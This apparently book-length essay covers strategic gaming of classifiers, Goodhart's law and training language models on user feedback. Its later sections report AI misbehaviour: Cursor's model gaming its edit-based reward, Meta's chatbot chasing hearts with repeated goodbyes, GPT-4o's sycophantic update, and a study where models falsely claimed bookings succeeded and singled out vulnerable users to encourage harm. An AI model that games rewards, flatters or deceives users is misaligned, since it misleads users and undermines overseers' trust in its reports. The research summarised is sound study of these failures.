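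The Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts people (*f* = 1) or rejects them (*f* = −1). A Contestant with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that makes

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

as large as possible. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant will change their features if that costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

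Hardt and colleagues describe a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 50 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs the family 0.05 on the same scale. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school sets the bar at 50, homes that started with only 11 books can reach it, whereas a bar of 89 will be reached only by homes that started with at least 50.

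The higher bar restores the school's accuracy, but families with between 50 and 88 books now have to buy books they don't want. The higher bar also works only if buying books is equally hard for everyone. Suppose each book is twice the sacrifice for a poorer family, at 0.10. That family will buy at most 19 books, so the school turns away poorer pupils it wanted to admit, those whose homes started with 50 to 69. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) makes the general point that a rule can become less fair when it is easier for one group to game than for another.

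The Jury also needs to know roughly what gaming costs. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a malware link to get past a filter also defeats the purpose of the message. Their filter beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their estimate of its cost was inaccurate. But they prove that for more complicated costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable.

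Hardt and colleagues point out that even when a rule is secret, people can often infer it from its decisions, as ride-hailing drivers try to do when they compare notes.

### Gaming and real improvement

Strategic classification treats every change people make as gaming, even the changes the designer hoped for. A pupil who studies for a test changes their score but also learns something. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a designer who sees only the scores can get people to study instead of cheat.

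In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test score and the homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score only. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2. If the test and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best use of time as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

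The general condition in this example is

(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8. A student could then match the scores from an hour's study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 of copying, and have 12 minutes to spare, so no weighting of the two scores could make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any formula that never penalises a higher score can encourage the right effort, a simple weighted sum can too, so a more complicated formula of this kind would not help.

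A false scan in an Amazon warehouse improves a worker's measured speed but not the accuracy of the stock. Honest work improves both, so a score that combined speed with spot checks of the shelves might make honest work the better choice, even if false scans remained the fastest way to raise the speed figure. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the designer knows how much each kind of effort adds to each score, but this is hard to estimate.

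Repeated rounds can also favour real improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a later version of the model in which improvement carries over to future rounds and gaming does not. Suppose what a student learns this term still counts fully next term. An hour of studying would then add 2 points to the grade in each of the two terms, or 4 in all. An hour of cheating that earns 5 points would add 2.5 to the grade, in the first term only.

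A designer still has to know which changes are improvements. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. Past records may show that pupils with more books do better, but not whether buying books would help. Books may teach children, or parents who like reading may both buy books and help with homework. To find out, the school could give books to randomly chosen families and compare their children's later results with those of other pupils. Similarly, if a score rises after someone adopts a workaround, the log does not show whether the thing the score is meant to measure also improved.

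### Predictions that change what they predict

People may respond to a prediction in ways that alter the data used to make the next one. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. Let θ be a model and *D*(θ) the data that appear once the model is in use. The model is *performatively stable* if, for every alternative model θ′,

error of θ on *D*(θ) ≤ error of θ′ on *D*(θ)

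In other words, retraining on the data that the model helped to produce gives the same model again.

A stable model can be badly wrong about the world. In the earlier example of two police squares with equal crime, suppose the model forecasts 12 recorded offences in A and eight in B. The police send the car to A, and the new records match the forecast exactly. A forecast of eight in A and 12 in B would have been just as accurate, because the police would have sent the car to B, but neither forecast shows that the squares have equal crime.

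More data of the same kind will not correct this. The department would have to deviate from the forecast, for example by choosing the car's square at random on some days. Officers who ignore the forecast create some of this variation by accident, but it helps only if the department knows where they went.

A designer could also look for the model with the least error on the data that results from its own use, including people's responses to it. In strategic classification this is the Jury's problem, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best overall solution is computationally intractable. This approach would not help in the police example, because both misleading forecasts already have zero error. The department aims to prevent crime, and a model can predict police records perfectly without contributing to that.

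### Four ways a measure stops working

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and only one requires people to game the measure.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest | A top-rated driver partly had generous passengers |
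| Extremal | A link that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for extreme ones | Moderate AI use may go with more work done, but 400 times the average does not |
| Causal | Raising the score does nothing for the objective, because something else caused both | A school gives families books, but parents' interest in reading was what helped |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the measure | Amazon drivers hang phones near a delivery station |

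The regressional variant has a simple formula. Suppose a driver's score is the sum of quality and luck, the two are unrelated, and both follow a bell curve. Then, on average:

quality above average = score above average × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of luck)

If quality and luck vary equally, a driver whose rating is 0.2 stars above average is probably only about 0.1 stars better than average. A company that promotes its highest-rated drivers will therefore find that they are worse on average than their ratings suggest, even if all of them are honest, and should not take this as evidence of cheating.

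The variants also need different remedies. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of luck but doesn't stop people from hanging phones in trees. Punishing people who exploit a measure won't make an extreme score informative. A school that gives away books needs a different programme rather than stricter rules.

### What a workaround reveals

The same act can have at least five explanations. The target itself may be wrong, or a sound target may have a poor proxy. Users and owners may want different things. The system may lack information that users have on the spot, or users may misunderstand how the system works. The table gives an observation that would point to each one.

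| Explanation | Possible case | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Philadelphia officers told to stay in their squares while calls wait | When officers follow the instruction fully, the department itself likes the result less |
| Poor proxy for a sound objective | Warehouse workers who scan printed copies of barcodes | The score rises, but an independent check, such as a stock count, shows no matching gain |
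| Conflict of interest | Drivers in Dhaka who take trips offline | The practice continues when everyone understands the rules, but shrinks if the company takes a smaller commission |
| Missing local information | Lagos drivers who leave the app's route | Their passengers arrive sooner, even when the drivers gain nothing by it |
| False belief | Drivers who think Uber withholds rides when they are close to a bonus | Drivers one ride short get as many offers as others nearby, and those who see the figures stop acting on the belief |

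The last row shows why a company should test a belief before trying to correct it. Möhlmann and colleagues reported that Uber drivers believed they received fewer offers when close to a bonus, but not whether this was true. If it was, the drivers had discovered a conflict of interest.

One way to look for mistaken or missing beliefs is to tell people the rules and see what changes. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026, requires companies to explain to workers the main factors behind their automated decisions. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated the effect of such disclosure on 500 drivers in Manhattan, using language models to make each driver's decisions with the goal of maximising that driver's income. The models declined about 80 percent of the platform's paid offers to move to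 another area when they did not know its rules, and about 25 percent when they did.

In that simulation, more than two thirds of the refusals disappeared once the models were given the rules. The rest came from models that still predicted they would earn more by refusing, which suggests that their interests conflicted with the platform's. Real drivers might not believe the company's explanation, or might use it to find new tricks. Disclosing the rules reduced the simulated platform's profit by 3.7 percent when the platform sent drivers to places where it had just lost customers, but had no effect when it sent them according to a demand forecast.

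A company that explains its rules should therefore measure outcomes as well as behaviour. Listeners in the experiment by Cen and colleagues used the like button more when they thought likes mattered, so a change in behaviour after an announcement does not show that users' earlier behaviour was based on a mistake.

Wrong objectives and conflicts of interest are the hardest to separate, because a target that suits the owners can still be wrong for the workers. One test is whether the owners would change the target if they saw everything it caused. A police department would probably not want officers to ignore urgent calls. Uber can understand exactly why drivers dislike its commission and still want to keep it.

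Many workarounds have more than one cause. The log-offs at Reagan National exploited a poor proxy, because the software counted drivers who were online instead of those who were available. But the drivers told WJLA they did it because Uber kept 35 to 40 percent of the money. Uber could test how much each cause contributed by counting any driver who was in the car park a few minutes earlier as still available, so that logging off no longer raised the fare. If the drivers then stayed online and took rides as usual, the proxy was most of the problem. If they started refusing low-fare rides or organised longer log-offs, Uber would have fixed the measure without resolving the dispute about pay.

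## Tests of training on what users do and say

A company that runs a language model can train it further on what its users did. Whether this improves the model depends on which behaviour the company uses and how it interprets that behaviour.

### From a chat log to a training example

Developers usually train a chatbot's model to predict text from a huge collection, fine-tune it on good answers to sample requests, and then adjust it towards answers that score well on some measure of quality. The later stages can use data on user behaviour. A rating is a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart on one answer. A preference pair is two answers to the same request, with a record of which one a person chose. Implicit feedback comes from the user's messages, and edits show what a user did with the answer, such as keeping or deleting code. Companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict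 ratings or choices, so that they can score far more answers than users rate.

Suppose a user asks for "a summary of this report", gets 400 words, and then writes, "Summarise the report in two sentences." In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested a way of turning such a message into training data. A language model reads the conversation and labels the second message as rephrasing, a type of negative feedback. A stronger model receives the first request, the long answer and the rephrased request, and writes a two-sentence summary. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the user's first request paired with this new summary.

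The finished example leaves out the second message, so it teaches the model to answer "a summary of this report" with two sentences. That is right if most people who ask for a summary want a short one, but this user may just have been in a hurry.

A ritual could get into the data in the same way. Suppose the user had resent the first request with "I'll tip you $200" added and by luck got a better answer. The labelling model could reasonably label the first answer a failure and the second a success. The log would then contain the same false evidence for tipping that convinced the user.

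### Complaints in LMSYS and WildChat

Liu and colleagues used two collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. They labelled every user message except the first in each of 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat.

Feedback was common, and most of it was negative. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 (the researchers dropped one faulty conversation) and 24 of 25. These shares overstate how often people complain. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project whose annotators had found feedback in them, and every conversation in both sets had at least two user messages, which excludes people who got what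 they wanted from the first answer and left.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label larger samples. When they checked its labels against their own for whole conversations, it had found only 36 percent of the feedback, and only 61 percent of the messages it flagged were feedback.

Praise was rare, and many of the LMSYS requests that led to it were jailbreaks, with users encouraging the model to continue with something harmful. A company that trained on praise alone would reward answers it had tried to prevent, so Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints.

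They fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the new answers, so the small models could improve just by imitating a better model. To find out what the complaints added, the researchers compared answers written with and without them. The table shows the results for WildChat data on two tests scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

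| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised both models' scores on the short questions in MT-Bench but lowered them on the complex ones in WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than before training. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, but it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

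Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. They did not test this explanation, but the summary example shows how it could happen. A model that has learned to expect an unstated preference for brevity may shorten an answer that someone asked for in full.

### Errors that models miss

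Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They took answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 500 difficult questions, mostly in software and mathematics. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, planting an error in a different way each time, for a total of 2,000. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users is missing its last few words, so it deletes every user. Gemini also wrote a complaint about each error, explaining how to fix it.

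Gemini and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. They did the same for 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. The table shows how often a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged that the revision solved the problem.

| Errors and reviser | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% |
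| Planted errors, Qwen | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports a slightly smaller gain for Qwen on planted errors, from 49.2 to 80.8 percent. Even complaining only that the answer was wrong raised Gemini's rate by 3.4 points and Qwen's by about 10.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall. In cases where only the revision written with a real complaint had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time when Gemini had written it and 54 percent when Qwen had. Models seem poor at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. This may explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, since models scored those too. It is less clear that it explains the drop on WildBench, where the answers were not corrections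 of earlier ones.

The title overstates the finding. Gemini fixed 86 percent of the planted errors with no help, and the complaint turned failure into success in 205 of the 2,000 cases, about 10 percent. The simulated user was also always right, because the same model planted the error and wrote the complaint.

The test with real complaints could not detect when users were mistaken. It measured whether a revision did what the user asked, which is easier for a model that has read the request, even if the user is wrong. A model scored the revisions, and human ratings agreed with its scores only slightly more than chance would produce (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had already removed about half of the real complaints as matters of personal taste, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. They trained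 no models, so they did not test their expectation that the benefits would carry over to training.

### Learning from follow-ups and edits

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train models on real follow-up messages, without writing new answers. Their method asks how likely each word of the original answer would have been if the model had known what the user would say next:

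score of a word = log (probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose the model gave the first extra word a probability of 0.8 originally and 0.05 after reading the objection. The word's score is log (0.05 ÷ 0.8), or about −2.8, so training greatly reduces its probability. If the user had changed the subject instead, the scores would have been close to zero.

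The researchers used 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, at 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 points on instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

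This method depends on how the model interprets the user's follow-up. If a user wrongly "corrects" a right answer and the model accepts the correction, training will make the model more likely to give the wrong answer in the first place. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harm.

Edits are harder to misread, because a programmer who keeps code has usually found it good enough. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses these edits to update its coding model as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after such training, users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer messages expressing dissatisfaction. The new version was also about 10 percent faster, which may itself have pleased users.

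Training on edits also led to gaming, this time by the model. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the scoring.

### Hearts and goodbyes

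Meta tested training on user ratings in its Meta AI chatbot, where users can put a heart on an answer. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a Llama model, giving the heart signal a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

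| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one answer in 1,000, so a 28 percent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was still typing.

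People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Saying goodbye early does not make a conversation pleasant, so this is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Still, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions closely tracked how many hearts each version received, so Meta could treat a low prediction as a warning to look more closely before release.

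### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

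The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company sided with the users and released the update.

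OpenAI then watched how people used the model over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

User feedback contributed to the fault and helped expose it. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and a person who enjoys a compliment the first time may distrust it by the tenth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report training a version with the other changes but without the new signal. It is therefore unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

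### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of user approval by training models on little else. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, they rewarded answers the simulated users liked and penalised answers those users disliked.

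In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

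In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Most users preferred honest advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to identify and encourage them while still advising everyone else properly.

A simplified example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement, and the other 980 approve only of honest advice. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and give each the response it approves of gets all 1,000, so training on approval favours this behaviour.

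The harmful behaviour barely declined when the researchers mixed in standard safety data, even at up to 75 percent of the total, though the model did better on public safety tests. When only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that checked only average scores would have seen no problem.

The researchers chose settings where they expected manipulation, and they described the users' personalities in text that the model could read. Real users reveal less about themselves, at least at first. The experiment shows that models trained on approval can learn to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how many real users would reward such treatment. The models, from the Llama and Google Gemma 2 families, are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

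### Real users' approval

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me". Users who rate a draft before sending it can't yet know whether they will regret it. People also choose which conversations to rate, so these ratings may not represent everyone's reactions.

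In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied which answers people choose when shown two or more, and separated justified agreement from agreement with claims that call for correction. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the other 28.4 percent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 percent of the time, a margin of 8.6 points. The margin rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators recruited in five countries, the margin for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning that annotators chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

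Comparing the two datasets cannot establish that people want flattery for themselves and honesty for others, because the datasets also differ in their questions, their answers and the instructions people received. A fairer test would give the same pairs of answers to the person who asked and to a stranger.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal information affected inappropriate agreement more than training did. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised such agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. This may be relevant to the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

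Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

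This weakens the theory, held by some ChatGPT users, that human ratings created the problem. It does not rule out that the ratings signal in the GPT-4o update contributed to it, because the three open models were trained on fixed sets of preferences, not on their own users' reactions. A model can be sycophantic before release and become more so when it is trained on users' reactions.

### OpenAI's rules on user conversations

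OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists training as on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for the business, education and programming services. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Organisations can choose to share feedback and other data with OpenAI.

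These defaults affect which workarounds could reach OpenAI's training data. Someone who uses the chatbot as a companion through a personal account may contribute anchor words and goodnight rituals without intending to. An accountant who has found a way to get a long spreadsheet past the model's limits normally contributes nothing if they use a company account. The settings determine whose conversations OpenAI may use, but not whether it treats a rephrased request as a complaint.

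Published research shows that other companies use such data too. Meta's experiment used live conversations with its chatbot, and Cursor's training depends on what programmers do with its suggestions.

### The experiment nobody has run

Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary complaints and ratings rather than workarounds. Rating an answer, objecting to it and deleting unwanted code are all intended uses of these products, and rephrasing a request usually is too. The clearest workarounds in the data are the jailbreaks in LMSYS, and a model that learned from those users would learn to help them get past safeguards.

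Useful workarounds probably appear in the same logs, but the labels in these studies do not identify them. Someone who pastes a document in ten parts because the chatbot rejects the whole file has found a limitation without complaining about it. A program that looks for messages expressing dissatisfaction would miss this, and might count the conversation as a success if the user said thank you at the end.

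Researchers could test whether training on workarounds helps by planting faults in a working assistant, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers. They would give the assistant to real people who had agreed to use an imperfect tool. For example, an office assistant might silently ignore everything after the tenth item in a list, and some users would notice and start splitting their lists. The researchers could also spread a false tip that writing "urgent" makes the assistant more careful, and have the assistant ask for confirmation before deleting a file, which some users would find a way to avoid. They would then know which behaviors in the logs were repairs (splitting lists), rituals (writing "urgent") and evasions (avoiding the confirmation).

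They could next train three copies of the assistant, one on complaints alone, one on complaints and all workarounds, and one on complaints and only the workarounds that user interviews had identified as repairs. They would then randomly assign new users to one of these copies or to the original. A good result would be an assistant that handles long lists, ignores the word "urgent" and still asks before deleting files. People with an answer key should check the assistants' work, because users' ratings and model judges have both proved unreliable.

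A second round could test whether users behave strategically, as Cen and colleagues did with music listeners. The researchers would tell half the participants beforehand that the assistant learns from what they do, and check whether those participants hid their evasions or exaggerated their complaints.

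## Arguments for and against learning from workarounds

Training experiments could show whether learning from workarounds makes a system better at its job. They could not show whether a company ought to learn from people in this way, because some of those people may lose by it. The argument in favour has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot write down everything they want from a system.
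2. People who use the system, or work under it, see what the designers left out.
3. Their workarounds show what they saw.
4. Systems should therefore learn from workarounds.

### Contracts with missing terms

Economists and legal scholars know the first premise from contracts. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side expects delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, though the agreement mentions neither possibility. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such contracts with reward functions, the formulas that tell an AI system how good each outcome is. They argue that a reward function will differ from what people want for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps, and that this mismatch is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

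The people who write a contract or a reward function cannot foresee every situation. Some situations are too unlikely to be worth a clause, and some things that matter are impossible to measure or check. The writers may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more.

In one of the paper's examples, a worker carries boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the term missing from her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term and will knock the vase over.

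*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its mathematics that a designer's real objective is too complex to write down exactly.

One objection is that companies often know what they have left out. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that Uber pays British drivers for the drive to the passenger and the trip itself, but not for time spent waiting. It can therefore keep more drivers available without paying more. The first premise is still true, but it doesn't cover a gap like this one, where the company already knows about the omission and would learn nothing new about its own wishes from a workaround.

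### A stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn the first premise into a method. Their robot treats the objective it receives as evidence of what its designer wants, and trusts that evidence mainly in the kind of situation the designer had in mind. They assume that

probability of writing an objective ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

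where *β* is larger for a more competent designer. The robot reasons backwards from the written objective to the intentions that could have produced it.

For example, suppose a designer gives a robot 10 points for reaching a target and takes away 1 point per step. She tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. The robot later finds a three-step route with one step on lava and a six-step route with none. Under the scoring as written, the short route earns 7 points and the long one 4. But the designer might have wanted to take away 100 points instead of 1 for a step on lava, and the short route would then score −92. Her tests contained no lava, so both intentions fit what she wrote equally well, and a robot that prepares for the worst case takes the long route.

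In simulations on small maps, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava better than robots that took the objective literally. The task was harder when a program first sorted the terrain into familiar types, because the program could mistake lava for the target. A more basic fault is that the cautious robots would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such robots will need to ask the designer questions.

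The idea could apply to people, such as drivers with a target for the share of trips they accept. If fares depend only on time and distance, most trips pay about the same per hour, and asking drivers to accept most of them does little harm. If the company then starts varying pay from trip to trip, the same target can push drivers into trips that lose them money. The company should then trust the target less, and a rise in refusals would be a good reason to re-examine it.

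However, inverse reward design learns from what the designer wrote, not from what users do. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers goals from behaviour, but these are the goals of the person being observed. Gasser's engineers, who entered false temperatures to get correct results, had the same goal as the software's designers, so their workaround was good evidence of the designers' intentions. The drivers who hung phones in trees wanted more orders for themselves. To learn an objective from a workaround, a designer has to know whether the users who invented it shared the designer's goals.

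### People who cannot refuse

The second premise is often true. Drivers in Lagos knew which roads were blocked, and police officers in Philadelphia knew that calls were waiting. But some of the people a system harms most, like those on the Operation Laser list in Los Angeles, can do little about it.

In Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, a London driver called Khurram describes a 31-mile round trip from Mayfair to Heathrow for £22. He considered such fares unsustainable but felt forced to accept nearly every job, because "if I won't accept it, someone else will". Uber's records would show Khurram accepting low fares, while a driver with savings who refused the same trip would appear to be the dissatisfied one. A system that learned from refusals would respond to the driver who refused and might send Khurram more low-fare trips.

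Some people do not appear in the records. Ferrari and Graham (2021) report in *Fissures in Algorithmic Power* that migrants without the right to work have rented delivery riders' accounts. If a renter refuses a job, the system attributes the refusal to the account's owner.

A defender of learning from workarounds can reply that ignoring them would not help Khurram either. That is true, but it is a reason to ask people like him directly, through interviews or a union, rather than rely on records of workarounds that only some workers can use. A company could also give more weight to refusals by drivers who rarely refuse, though it would still learn nothing from drivers who never refuse.

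### What a refusal shows

The third premise is weaker, because a refused trip can have any of the five explanations for a workaround. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024) reviews research in which acceptance depended on factors including the distance to the passenger, surge pay, and the driver's working hours and employment status. Drivers on forums also say they avoid passengers with low ratings.

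Companies sometimes make it harder than necessary to learn from workarounds. DoorDash, an American delivery company, asks drivers to choose a reason when they decline an order. In Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), a driver declined a $3.50 delivery and pointed out that the menu had no option for "not enough money". Adding that option would be easy, but drivers would have reason to choose it even when it wasn't true.

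A refusal can also help the driver but harm someone else. The Points Guy reported that when Uber began showing Californian drivers the destination in advance, it warned them not to reject trips just to avoid particular neighbourhoods. A system that learned from such refusals could end up serving those neighbourhoods badly, even if no engineer intended it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's distinction between what an individual prefers and what a community would condemn offers a way to tell these cases apart. They want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn. The worker avoids breaking the vase because other people would blame her, whatever she thinks of vases. Most people would not blame a driver for refusing a trip that costs more than it pays, but many would blame one who refuses to enter a poor district. Applying this test requires the views of passengers and residents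 as well as drivers, and a refusal shows only the driver's view. Communities also disagree, so the test will not settle every case.

### Refusing as a way of bidding

People who know that a system learns from their behaviour can deliberately teach it. Two DoorDash drivers in Pennsylvania noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, which grew to about 40,000 members and urged them to reject any order paying less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* quotes a post saying that declining low offers "forces the algorithm to raise the base pay".

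Moderators enforced the $7 rule, an informal norm, by suspending members who questioned it. They called a suspension a trip to the dungeon, and one former moderator said she had suspended hundreds of people. Some critics thought a single minimum made no sense when prices differed from place to place, and others called the group toxic.

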